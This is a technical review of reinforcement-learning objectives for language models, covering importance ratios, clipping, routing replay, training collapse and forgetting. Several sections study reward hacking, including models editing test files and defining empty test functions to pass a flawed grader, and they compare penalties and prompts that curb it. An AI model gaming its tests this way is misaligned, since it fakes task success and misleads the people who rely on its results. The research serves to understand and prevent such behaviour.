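Say that exploits in the first mini-batch have raised the token's probability from 0.01 to 0.015. The second mini-batch contains another successful exploit, 400 tokens long, with the decisive token at position 200. That token now has a ratio of 1.5, and to keep things simple the others have ratios of exactly 1. Leaving aside the advantage and the division by length, the weights are:

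| Method | Tokens before | Decisive token | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, upper limit 1.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CISPO, cap 1.27 | 1 | 1.27 | 1 |
| Full-sequence ratio, no clipping | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Prefix ratio with CTPO's limits | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| GSPO, upper limit 1.0004 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VESPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

GRPO stops reinforcing the decision to edit the tests but keeps reinforcing the 200 tokens that carry it out. The model gets better at the exploit while choosing it only a little more often, although gradients from the later tokens may still raise the decisive token's probability. CISPO keeps reinforcing both. The full-sequence ratio increases the weight of the entire response, which is the correct adjustment if the reward is assumed to be correct, because the current policy is 1.5 times as likely to produce this response as the policy that sampled it.

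GSPO discards the whole response because its length-normalised ratio is about 1.001. If the response were longer than about 1,000 tokens, GSPO would reinforce all of it, including the decision. Small changes in the other tokens could also change whether GSPO discards or reinforces the response.

The zeros in the table probably matter more than the other differences. Yao and colleagues, who had questioned GRPO's ratio weight, also trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with GSPO's clipping, once with GSPO's ratio weights and once without. The two reward curves mostly overlapped. If weights so close to 1 have little effect on how fast a model learns correct solutions, there is no obvious reason they should matter more for exploits.

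None of these rules distinguishes an exploit from a genuine discovery. If the rare token began a proof by induction instead of an edit to the test file, the weights would be the same, so a clipping rule that slows learning of the exploit would also slow learning of the proof. Clipping also sets no lasting limit, because each round of sampling resets the ratios to 1. It can give developers more time to notice an exploit, but training will keep reinforcing the exploit until someone fixes the reward.

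### Chi-squared limits on visited states

A lasting limit has to measure distance from a fixed policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind. Let $b$ be the base policy, $R$ the true reward, $\tilde R$ the proxy, $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ their standard deviations under the base policy, and $r$ their correlation there. Then

$$\frac{J_R(\pi)-J_R(b)}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{J_{\tilde R}(\pi)-J_{\tilde R}(b)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,b)}\right).$$

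The chi-squared divergence here compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action in it. The proof standardises both rewards and subtracts $r$ times the true reward from the proxy. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can raise the remainder's mean by at most its standard deviation under the base policy times the square root of the divergence. If the proxy rises by more than this, the true reward must have risen too.

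The connection with importance weighting is direct. If one treats the whole response as a single action, the divergence is

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,b)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{b(y\mid x)}-1\Big]=\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim b}\Big(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{b(y\mid x)}\Big),$$

which is the variance of the full-sequence ratio with the base policy in the denominator. The quantity that makes off-policy estimates unreliable is also the one that limits how far a proxy can mislead. In both cases the data come from one policy and the conclusion concerns another, and the variance grows when the second policy favours responses that the first rarely produced.

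The guarantee weakens quickly as responses get longer, for the same reason. With a correlation of 0.8, responses of 1,000 tokens and a chi-squared divergence of 0.001 per token, the proxy has to improve by more than 0.79 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any true improvement. At 0.01 per token, it has to improve by about 87 standard deviations, which is unattainable in practice.

As a training penalty, the divergence can still discourage rare exploits. The table compares two behaviours that both end up in half of all responses:

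| Change in probability | Chi-squared | Square root of chi-squared | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| 0.001 to 0.5 | 249 | 15.8 | 2.76 |

The chi-squared divergence is about 750 times as large for the rare behaviour, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence that developers normally use is 19 times as large. But the objective that Laidlaw and colleagues derive penalises the square root of chi-squared, which is only 27 times as large. This larger penalty applies whether the rare behaviour is an exploit or a discovery.

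They tested both penalties in five environments with five random seeds each. For a language model trained on human preferences, they used a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The median true reward was 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 after training on the proxy without a penalty. It reached 16.81 with the Kullback–Leibler penalty and 16.94 with chi-squared. Both penalties therefore prevented the hacking, but the gap between them is smaller than the variation between seeds under the Kullback–Leibler penalty (0.27), so this result is only slight evidence for chi-squared.

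In the other environments, it mattered more whether the penalty covered visited states or only the choice of action in each state. In a simulation of insulin dosing, where the proxy put too much weight on cost, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step differed little from the base policy in any single action, but over time it took patients far outside the healthy range. With the chi-squared penalty on actions alone, the median true reward was $-74.8$ thousand, slightly worse than the base policy's $-72.6$ thousand. With the penalty on visited states and actions, it was $-47.6$ thousand. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for almost any divergence, penalties on action distributions can't guarantee an improvement in general.

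Small token-level changes can compound in a similar way over a long response, and limits on single tokens don't prevent it. However, the theorem is about penalties, so it doesn't apply to clipping. The usual penalty for text, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is also better than the insulin example suggests. The divergtences between two policies' next-token distributions, summed over each response and averaged over responses from the current policy, equal the divergence between the policies' distributions over whole responses. Chi-squared divergences don't add up this way, so a chi-squared penalty on single tokens could miss the compounding.

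### The closest evidence on ratios and hacking

No published study appears to compare reward hacking under token-level and sequence-level ratios while keeping everything else fixed. The closest evidence comes from flow-matching image models, which turn random noise into a picture over several steps. Reinforcement learning can treat each step as an action with its own ratio. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) reports that the average of these ratios drifts below 1 and that their variance differs from step to step. As a result, the upper clipping limit rarely restrains positive updates, and the model over-optimises the proxy reward. Normalising the ratios made the limits effective again and substantially reduced over-optimisation without reducing image quality. *UniGRPO* (2026), which trains a model to reason in text before it draws, adopted the same normalisation because ineffective clipping had led to severe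 reward hacking.

There is some evidence that a badly centred ratio can make reward hacking worse. However, the evidence concerns whether clipping works, and both versions compute one ratio per step.

Language models could have a similar problem, since log-ratios average slightly below zero under the behaviour policy. If responses are 10,000 tokens long, with a chi-squared divergence of 0.001 per token, uncorrelated log-ratios and no relation between ratio and reward, GSPO's original clipping limits would remove about 0.2 percent of successful responses and 74 percent of failed ones from the update. The update would keep nearly every rewarded response, including exploits, and lose most of the failures that might have balanced them. Whether this increases reward hacking is an open question.

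### Sampling under one prompt and training under another

The choice of ratio should matter most when the two policies differ greatly at a few tokens. Some training methods create this situation by design. If a model fails every attempt at a problem, GRPO provides no learning signal, so developers add a hint to the prompt, collect some successes, and train the model to produce them without the hint.

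*Beacon* (2026), a method for visual reasoning, uses the token-level ratio

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x^{h},y_{<t})},$$

where $x^h$ is the prompt with the hint. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) also puts the hinted policy in the denominator, on the grounds that it is the policy that wrote the responses. *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025) likewise samples with a hint and computes the gradient for the original question. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the mismatch by keeping the hint in the prompt for both sampling and training, and removes it only when the model is in use.

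Suppose the hint raises the probability of a decisive token from 0.001 to 0.9 and leaves the probabilities of the other 999 tokens in a successful response unchanged. The correct token-level ratio for the decisive token is 0.0011, so the update hardly reinforces that token but reinforces the rest at full weight. The full-sequence ratio reduces the weight of the entire response to 0.0011. GSPO's length-normalised ratio is 0.993, and because clipping keeps successful responses whose ratio is below the range, GSPO would reinforce the decisive token almost fully. If the hint pointed to a loophole, GSPO would teach the model to exploit it on the plain prompt much faster than a token-level ratio would. This too is inference, since these methods aim to improve accuracy on hard problems.

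Research on reward hacking has so far used the same prompt for sampling and training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tests *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt openly invites the exploit. Its training prompt included a sentence saying that the test would pass if the model did "this" without errors, and its evaluation prompt left that sentence out. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B exploited the loophole nearly 100 percent of the time during training and almost never during evaluation. If the researchers had sampled responses with the sentence and trained on them without it, the choice of importance ratio would probably have had a large effect on how much of the exploit survived.

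## Training collapse and the persistence of learned behaviour

"Stability" can refer to how smoothly training runs or to whether a model keeps a learned behaviour, such as an exploit, afterwards. In *stable training*, reward, entropy and token probabilities change gradually while the model keeps improving. A *stable disposition* is a tendency, such as honesty or taking shortcuts, that survives further training and appears under prompts the model wasn't trained on. Training can be stable even when it teaches the model to cheat. Research on importance ratios has mostly measured the stability of training, so there is much less evidence about dispositions.

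Unstable training can end in collapse, in which reward falls sharply and the model's text degenerates. In the GSPO paper, Zheng and colleagues report that collapse is often irreversible. Going back to an earlier checkpoint didn't help, even when they also retuned the clipping range, allowed longer responses or switched to other questions. This suggests that the damage starts before the reward falls. The reward can also be slow to fall. Hu and colleagues switched a healthy model's loss from averaging within each response to averaging over all tokens. About 150 updates later, the share of responses cut off at the length limit had risen from 18.8 to 45.3 percent, while the reward had fallen only from 0.430 to 0.403.

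### How a small change switches experts

Mixture-of-experts models are especially prone to collapse. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small component called the *router* gives every expert a score $s_i$ for the current token and selects the $K$ experts with the highest scores. With $I_i=1$ for a selected expert and 0 for the rest, the layer mixes their outputs $E_i(h)$ as follows:

$$\text{output}=\sum_i g_iE_i(h),\qquad g_i=\frac{I_i\,e^{s_i}}{\sum_j I_j\,e^{s_j}}.$$

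Suppose a router picks the two highest-scoring of four experts, whose scores are 2.0, 1.001, 1.000 and 0.2. The first two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the third score rises by 0.002, the third expert replaces the second and gets its weight of 0.27. This negligible change in one score replaces more than a quarter of the mixture and changes the input to the next layer's router.

Training updates change the router's weights and its inputs, so they cause many switches between experts. On the 48-layer model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, Zheng and colleagues found that about 10 percent of the experts active for a given response changed with each update. They report that the problem is more prominent in deeper models, as one would expect if switches in early layers cause more switches in later ones. When experts switch, the token-level ratio compares probabilities from two partly different networks, so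 it can fluctuate drastically even after a small update.

Rounding differences between the inference and training engines also change which experts process a token, even when the model's weights haven't been updated. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated about 20 million tokens with Qwen3-30B-A3B and ran the same text through the training engine. About 10 percent of the routers chose a different set of experts, and 94 percent of tokens went through a different expert in at least one layer.

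Ma and colleagues' 10 percent is the share of routers with any difference between engines, while the GSPO figure of 10 percent is the share of active experts that change after one training update. The model uses eight experts per layer, so if a differing router usually swaps one of them, the engines disagree on about 1.3 percent of the active experts. By this estimate, one training update changes roughly eight times as many experts as switching engines does.

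Even so, the differences between the two engines matter. Their estimated Kullback–Leibler divergence was 0.0015 for this mixture-of-experts model and 0.00064 for the dense model Qwen3-8B. Tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the mixture-of-experts model.

### How Routing Replay works

Routing Replay removes the switches by reusing each recorded $I_i$ when it computes probabilities for training, which keeps the choice of experts fixed. It still computes the scores $s_i$ with the current weights, so the mixing weights $g_i$ can change and the router can learn.

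Vanilla Routing Replay (R2) replays the training software's routing choices, which prevents switches caused by updates but not those caused by the change from generating to training software. Rollout Routing Replay (R3) replays the generating software's choices and prevents both. In tests by Ma and colleagues, R3 halved the divergence between the two kinds of software to 0.00075, close to the dense model's level.

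Zheng and colleagues argued for GSPO partly because replay takes extra memory and communication and may limit what the model can learn. The overhead now looks small, since R3 reduced throughput by about 3 percent and took at most 2.5 gigabytes of ordinary memory per machine. The possible limit on learning is harder to dismiss, because replay trains the model with experts it might not choose when in use.

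### The Qwen team's runs on fresh data

In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (December 2025), Zheng and colleagues reported a set of runs with token-level ratios that used hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours in total. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on example responses, then trained it on 4,096 mathematics problems with a reward of 1 or 0. As a stress test, they ran the generation engine at 8-bit precision and the training engine at 16-bit, which makes the mismatch between the two large.

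The baseline, MiniRL, is close to plain REINFORCE. It subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation or the response length. Each token's weight is the full token-level ratio, which includes both the staleness and engine-mismatch factors and is capped at 5. Clipping depends only on the staleness factor.

In the first experiments, every batch got a single update. The staleness factor was therefore 1, clipping never acted, and the ratio corrected only for the engines. The team also tried leaving out that correction, adding a division by length, and combining each variant with R3:

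| Objective | Without replay | With R3 |
|---|---|---|
| Engine correction | stable, best results | no improvement |
| Engine correction, division by length | stable, lower accuracy | lower still |
| No engine correction | rapid collapse | rapid collapse |

Entropy also dropped sharply when the engine correction was missing. Zheng and colleagues conclude that an objective works only if it preserves the first-order approximation to expected reward. The results only partly support this, because dividing by length also breaks the approximation, yet those runs stayed stable and merely learned less. The experiment is much better evidence for the engine correction itself, since removing it made the most stable run fail.

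R3 did not keep the uncorrected run from collapsing, although Ma and colleagues trained stably with R3 and no engine correction. Zheng and colleagues point out that Ma's runs lasted at most 180 steps and generated text at 16-bit precision. Replay makes the engines use the same experts, but each expert still computes a slightly different result in each engine. At 8-bit precision, the remaining mismatch may be large enough to cause collapse.

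The two groups also disagree about whether the engine correction is enough without replay. In Ma's single-update runs on a fine-tuned model, plain GRPO collapsed at step 60, and adding a correction capped at 2 only delayed collapse to step 105. The run with R3 completed all 180 steps without collapsing. When training started from the base model, the correction alone was enough. The groups used different caps and objectives, so it's unclear why the correction sufficed for the other group but only sometimes for Ma's.

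### Two, four and eight updates per batch

The Qwen team then made two, four or eight updates from each batch, so some updates used stale data. At two and four updates, training collapsed early if either clipping or replay was missing. With both in place, R2 did better than R3 at two updates, but R3 did better at four and eight, where the data were staler. R2 couldn't keep training stable in those runs, and its best accuracy before collapse was slightly below R3's.

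Zheng and colleagues hypothesise that this reflects a trade-off, since only R2 keeps the model's own choice of experts for the first update on each batch. With two updates per batch, the first uses half the data, so the harm from R3's distortion would outweigh the benefit of its closer match. With eight, R2 has this advantage for only an eighth of the data. The hypothesis fits the results.

Except for the runs that divided by length, stable runs reached similar peak accuracy on fresh and stale data. Stale data therefore lowered accuracy in these experiments mainly when it made training collapse.

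Clipping and replay may not be necessary in every setup. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool, using responses about eight updates old. They weighted tokens by the full token-level ratio, without PPO-style clipping. After 1,000 updates, a run with no replay and no filter on stale responses averaged 64.0 percent on three benchmarks, compared with 64.7 percent for a run with R3 and a strict filter. A third run, with a looser filter and no replay, reached 66.5 percent.

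These runs used one update per batch, averaged the loss within each response, and had the model answer without extended reasoning. Any of these choices could have made training less likely to collapse. The Qwen team's finding still holds for its own setup, which used long reasoning, low-precision generation and repeated updates.

### What remains of GSPO's advantage

In the original GSPO experiment, GRPO needed replay to converge on a mixture-of-experts model and GSPO didn't. The GSPO paper attributes this difference to token-level ratios being fundamentally unsuitable. But the Qwen team later trained the same kind of model stably with token-level ratios, and didn't need replay when the data was fresh.

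The GSPO paper's formula for GRPO has no engine correction, so GRPO was tested without the component whose removal caused collapse in the later runs. GSPO also lacked it but still trained stably, so its tolerance of noisy routing was a real advantage.

The experiments by Ma and colleagues show how much of that advantage survives once routing is fixed. They made eight updates per batch for up to 180 steps, with the same clipping limits for GRPO and GSPO as in the original comparison. Accuracy is the best average on four mathematics benchmarks at any checkpoint:

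| Method | Accuracy | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.8 | step 120 |
| GSPO | 66.8 | none |
| GRPO with R3 | 68.1 | none |
| GSPO with R3 | 69.0 | none |

Replay shrinks GSPO's lead from 18 points to about 1, which is too little to mean much without repeat runs. Most of the original gap therefore seems to come from how the two methods handle switching experts. GSPO averages a few extreme token ratios over a long response, and replay prevents many of them from arising. The comparison barely supports the broader argument that the ratio must cover the same unit as the reward.

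R3 also helped GRPO outside mathematics. On a software engineering task, plain GRPO collapsed after about 90 steps and solved at most 31.8 percent of problems. With R3, the run stayed stable and reached 38.6 percent.

### Which part of the ratio is dispensable

Several of the studies described earlier found that removing the ratio weight had little effect, while the Qwen team removed a different part of the ratio and found that this caused rapid collapse.

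Suppose the generating software gives a token a probability of 0.010, while the training software gives it 0.012 under the old weights and 0.0126 under the current ones. The staleness factor is $0.0126/0.012=1.05$, the engine factor is $0.012/0.010=1.2$, and the full ratio is their product, 1.26. Zhang and colleagues, who propose LGPO, recomputed the old probabilities with the training software. Their GRPO baseline would therefore give this token a weight of 1.05 with the correction and 1 without it, and neither version includes the engine factor. In the Qwen team's single-update runs, the staleness factor was 1 by construction, so removing the correction would change the token's weight from 1.2 to 1.

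Wang and colleagues also removed the staleness factor when they set GRPO's ratios to 1. These studies therefore show that the staleness weight is unnecessary when the data are fairly fresh and something else limits the updates. They don't show that a developer can ignore a large gap between engines.

Zhang and colleagues also tested staler data, using 16 updates per batch. LGPO, which uses no importance ratio and drops the responses the model is most confident in, finished training on the Countdown puzzle with a reward of 0.76, compared with 0.66 for GRPO, which uses ratios and clipping. They still expect LGPO to degrade once the data are stale enough.

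Limits on the updates seem harder to remove. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Group Policy Gradient, which drops the importance ratio, clipping and the reference model but requires fresh samples. When Zhang and colleagues tried a similar objective on stale data, with two updates per batch, both runs collapsed within about 180 steps unless they added a strong penalty for diverging from the reference model. But Dr. GRPO remained stable for 300 steps without clipping, and its final reward was 0.73, compared with 0.74 with clipping. Zhang and colleagues attribute this stability to Dr. GRPO's smaller updates, since it doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation.

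Fresh data didn't prevent collapse in their experiments either. GRPO with a single update per batch improved at first and later failed, while GRPO with two updates stayed stable. They attribute the failure to the lack of clipping, which has no effect with a single update because every ratio is 1. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the reference model didn't help, and the reward in that run fell to zero around step 900.

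Yet the Qwen team's most stable training was also single-update, so clipping couldn't act there either. The results may differ because the Qwen team corrected for engine mismatch and Zhang's group didn't. Mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang's two-update run presumably had a similar mismatch and survived, perhaps because clipping limited the damage. Zhang and colleagues don't report repeating the single-update run with an engine correction, which would test whether the correction matters.

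### Removing tokens or whole responses

Unlike the comparisons of GRPO and GSPO, an experiment by Hu and colleagues on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept token-level weights throughout and changed only whether individual tokens or whole responses were removed. They measured how far each sampled token's probability had moved since generation, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions over two outcomes, "this token" and "any other token". One version removed a whole response if its average divergence exceeded 0.001, and the other removed each token whose divergence exceeded 0.001.

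The version that removed whole responses stayed stable for 2,160 steps and ended at 53.1 percent on the AMC 2023 mathematics competition. The version that removed tokens peaked at 51.9 percent, then fell to 26.3 percent by step 1,237. Its reward dropped from 0.18 to 0.01, and its entropy rose from 0.37 to 5.6. This is the clearest evidence so far that removing tokens rather than whole responses can determine whether training collapses, even when the importance weights are the same.

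Hu and colleagues correctly argue that removing a token leaves the later tokens still conditioned on it. The two rules also differ in what they remove. At this threshold, the token-level rule removes a token whose probability moves from 0.50 to 0.53, while the sequence-level rule can keep a response containing many such tokens if the probabilities of the rest have barely changed.

The token rule also ignores the sign of the advantage, so it discards updates that would bring a token's probability back towards its old value, which PPO's clipping keeps. Tokens that had drifted far could therefore receive no correction, and this might explain the collapse just as well. The result doesn't show that PPO's token-level clipping would fail in the same way.

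Removing whole responses isn't always safe either. In earlier runs, the same group kept only responses whose length-normalised ratio was between 0.999 and 1.001. This rejected up to 99 percent of the data, and training collapsed. GSPO's original limits are even tighter, so they probably depend on computing both probabilities with the same software.

With token removal, training collapsed only after more than a thousand steps. Another model trained by Hu and colleagues improved for about 4,000 updates without the filter on whole responses, then stalled at 30.6 percent accuracy. With the filter, it reached 33.7 percent. A run of a few hundred steps is therefore weak evidence that a method is stable, and many published comparisons are no longer than that.

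### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Even a stable training run can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses earlier abilities while learning a new task. Two studies from 2025 found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, and both attribute the difference to on-policy data.

*RL's Razor* (2025) separated the effect of on-policy data from the effect of learning from wrong answers. On a set of science questions, it compared four methods:

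| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own current answers | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| A fixed dataset | supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

Both methods that trained the model on its own answers preserved more of its earlier knowledge than the two that used a fixed dataset. They also reached the same performance on the new task with a smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. The paper found that this divergence predicts forgetting.

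Two models can learn a task equally well but move very different distances from the original model. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in style A with probability 0.3 and in style B with probability 0.001, and is otherwise wrong. Nearly all the correct answers sampled during reinforcement learning are in style A, so the model will usually end up writing nearly all its answers that way. Its divergence from the original model is then about $\log(1/0.3)=1.2$ nats. Supervised training on a dataset written in style B ends at $\log(1/0.001)=6.9$ nats. Both models answer correctly every time, but the second has moved almost six times as far. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the same explanation in general terms, that on-policy methods learn from outputs the model already produces with reasonable probability.

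*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that on-policy data mattered more than how a method estimates advantages or whether it penalises divergence from the original model. It suggests that approximately on-policy data, such as responses sampled asynchronously or at the start of each pass through the data, might be enough. If so, the moderate staleness in most of the experiments on importance ratios probably doesn't remove the benefit.

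The benefit extends to supervised fine-tuning. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed the model's own outputs into supervised training on a series of tasks. Without replay, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a backward-transfer score of −13.93, where a negative score means that performance on earlier tasks fell. Replaying the model's own outputs at a 10 percent budget brought the score to −0.65. With a 1 percent budget it was −2.29, about 46 percent less forgetting than with ordinary replay.

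These studies compared sources of data, so they don't show whether one ratio causes less forgetting than another. If divergence from the original model predicts forgetting in reinforcement learning too, a method that reaches the same accuracy with less divergence should cause less forgetting. Wang and colleagues' run without ratio weights reached accuracy comparable to ordinary GRPO's with less divergence from the reference model, so it might also have caused less forgetting, but they didn't test it on unrelated tasks.

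### When a habit spreads to other prompts

Besides making a model forget abilities, training can give it new dispositions, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. The prompt used in training can strongly affect how widely a new disposition spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case that OpenAI described in April 2026. Training had rewarded creature metaphors when the prompt asked for a nerdy persona, and the model then began to mention goblins under other personas too.

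Researchers have proposed that a model has a default persona, which it adopts without special instructions and which influences its behaviour under other prompts. If so, behaviour learned through training that changes the default persona should spread widely, while behaviour learned under a very different persona should stay local. To test this, they fine-tuned two small models on four behaviours, including goblin mentions and reward hacking, under each of 15 system prompts, producing 120 models. Before training, they measured how much the model's activations under each prompt differed from those under the default prompt. The greater the difference, the more the learned behaviour stayed confined to its training prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

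When a model first learned to mention goblins under the default prompt, sycophancy learned later under other prompts spread more widely. The gap between the rate of sycophancy under the training prompt and its rate elsewhere shrank from 20.7 to 7.4 percentage points. Learning a trait can therefore affect later training in ways that a test for that trait wouldn't reveal.

These experiments used supervised training. Zhao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems whose grader had a loophole. The model could define the test function itself, and an empty definition earned the same reward as a correct solution. Training used a system prompt that described the model as an expert Python programmer. To keep the habit from forming, they added a penalty on the model's behaviour under a different prompt, the default one:

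$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{GRPO}}(\theta;s_{\mathrm{train}})+w\,\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_{\mathrm{default}},x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_{\mathrm{default}},x)\big)\big].$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $s$ is the system prompt, $x$ is the problem and $w$ is 0.05. The GRPO term rewards the model for solving problems as a programmer, while the second term keeps its answers close to the original ones when there is no system prompt. They tested each model under four prompts, one of which explicitly forbade reward hacking. The table averages accuracy over the prompts and gives the range of hacking rates, in percent, with three training runs per method:

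| Training | Accuracy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 0 |
| GRPO | 44.0 | 42 to 55 |
| GRPO, usual penalty under the training prompt | 40.3 | 0 |
| GRPO, penalty under the default prompt | 44.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| GRPO, inoculation prompt | 39.1 | 23 to 45 |

With plain GRPO, the model cheated in 54 percent of its answers even when the prompt told it not to. Both penalties prevented the cheating, but the usual one also prevented most of the gain in accuracy. These results are averages over runs that varied considerably, so the difference in hacking is far more certain than the difference in accuracy. Inoculation prompting, which nearly eliminated hacking outside the training prompt in *Countdown-Code*, was unreliable here.

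The new penalty also stopped hacking under the training prompt, where it didn't apply directly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it made the exploit too rare for the model to discover and reinforce. Results from supervised training, where the examples demonstrate the exploit, fit this explanation. With a similar penalty, Qwen3-4B still hacked 74 percent of the time under its training prompt, while the rate under other prompts fell from 70 to 11 percent. So the penalty can keep a behaviour from spreading to other prompts, but it may not suppress one that the model has already found.

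### Dispositions under different ratios

None of the studies discussed here compares refusal, honesty or persona under token-level and sequence-level ratios. Zhao and colleagues used GRPO in all their reinforcement learning runs, and the Qwen team measured accuracy, entropy and divergence between engines. The Qwen team also started another model three times, each time from examples written by a different model, and reached similar final accuracy. The three trained models may still have behaved differently in other respects.

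The ratio could still affect dispositions indirectly. On stale data, the choice of ratio affects which responses stay in the update and how far the policy drifts, and either could change how quickly a habit forms or how far it spreads. The results on forgetting and on default prompts make this plausible, but they don't show which ratio would be better for a given trait.

The closest measurement of behaviour is how often a model calls a tool. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use Python for mathematics. Under GRPO, the model stopped calling the tool within about 200 steps, yet it averaged 30.3 percent on three benchmarks at step 600. Under their own method, the model kept making about three calls per problem and reached 37.0 percent. The two methods differ in their baseline, their treatment of stale responses and their clipping, so the comparison can't show which difference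 caused the gap. Both methods weight individual tokens, so the comparison also doesn't test token-level against sequence-level ratios.

In two further tests, Hu and colleagues kept the importance ratio the same but changed which responses the model learned from or how much each one counted. When they trained only on successful responses, the model again stopped using the tool and its accuracy fell to 9.8 percent. When they averaged the loss over all tokens instead of within each response, tool calls fell to 2.2 per problem, compared with 4.0 under the original rule. A habit can therefore weaken or disappear without any change in the importance ratio.
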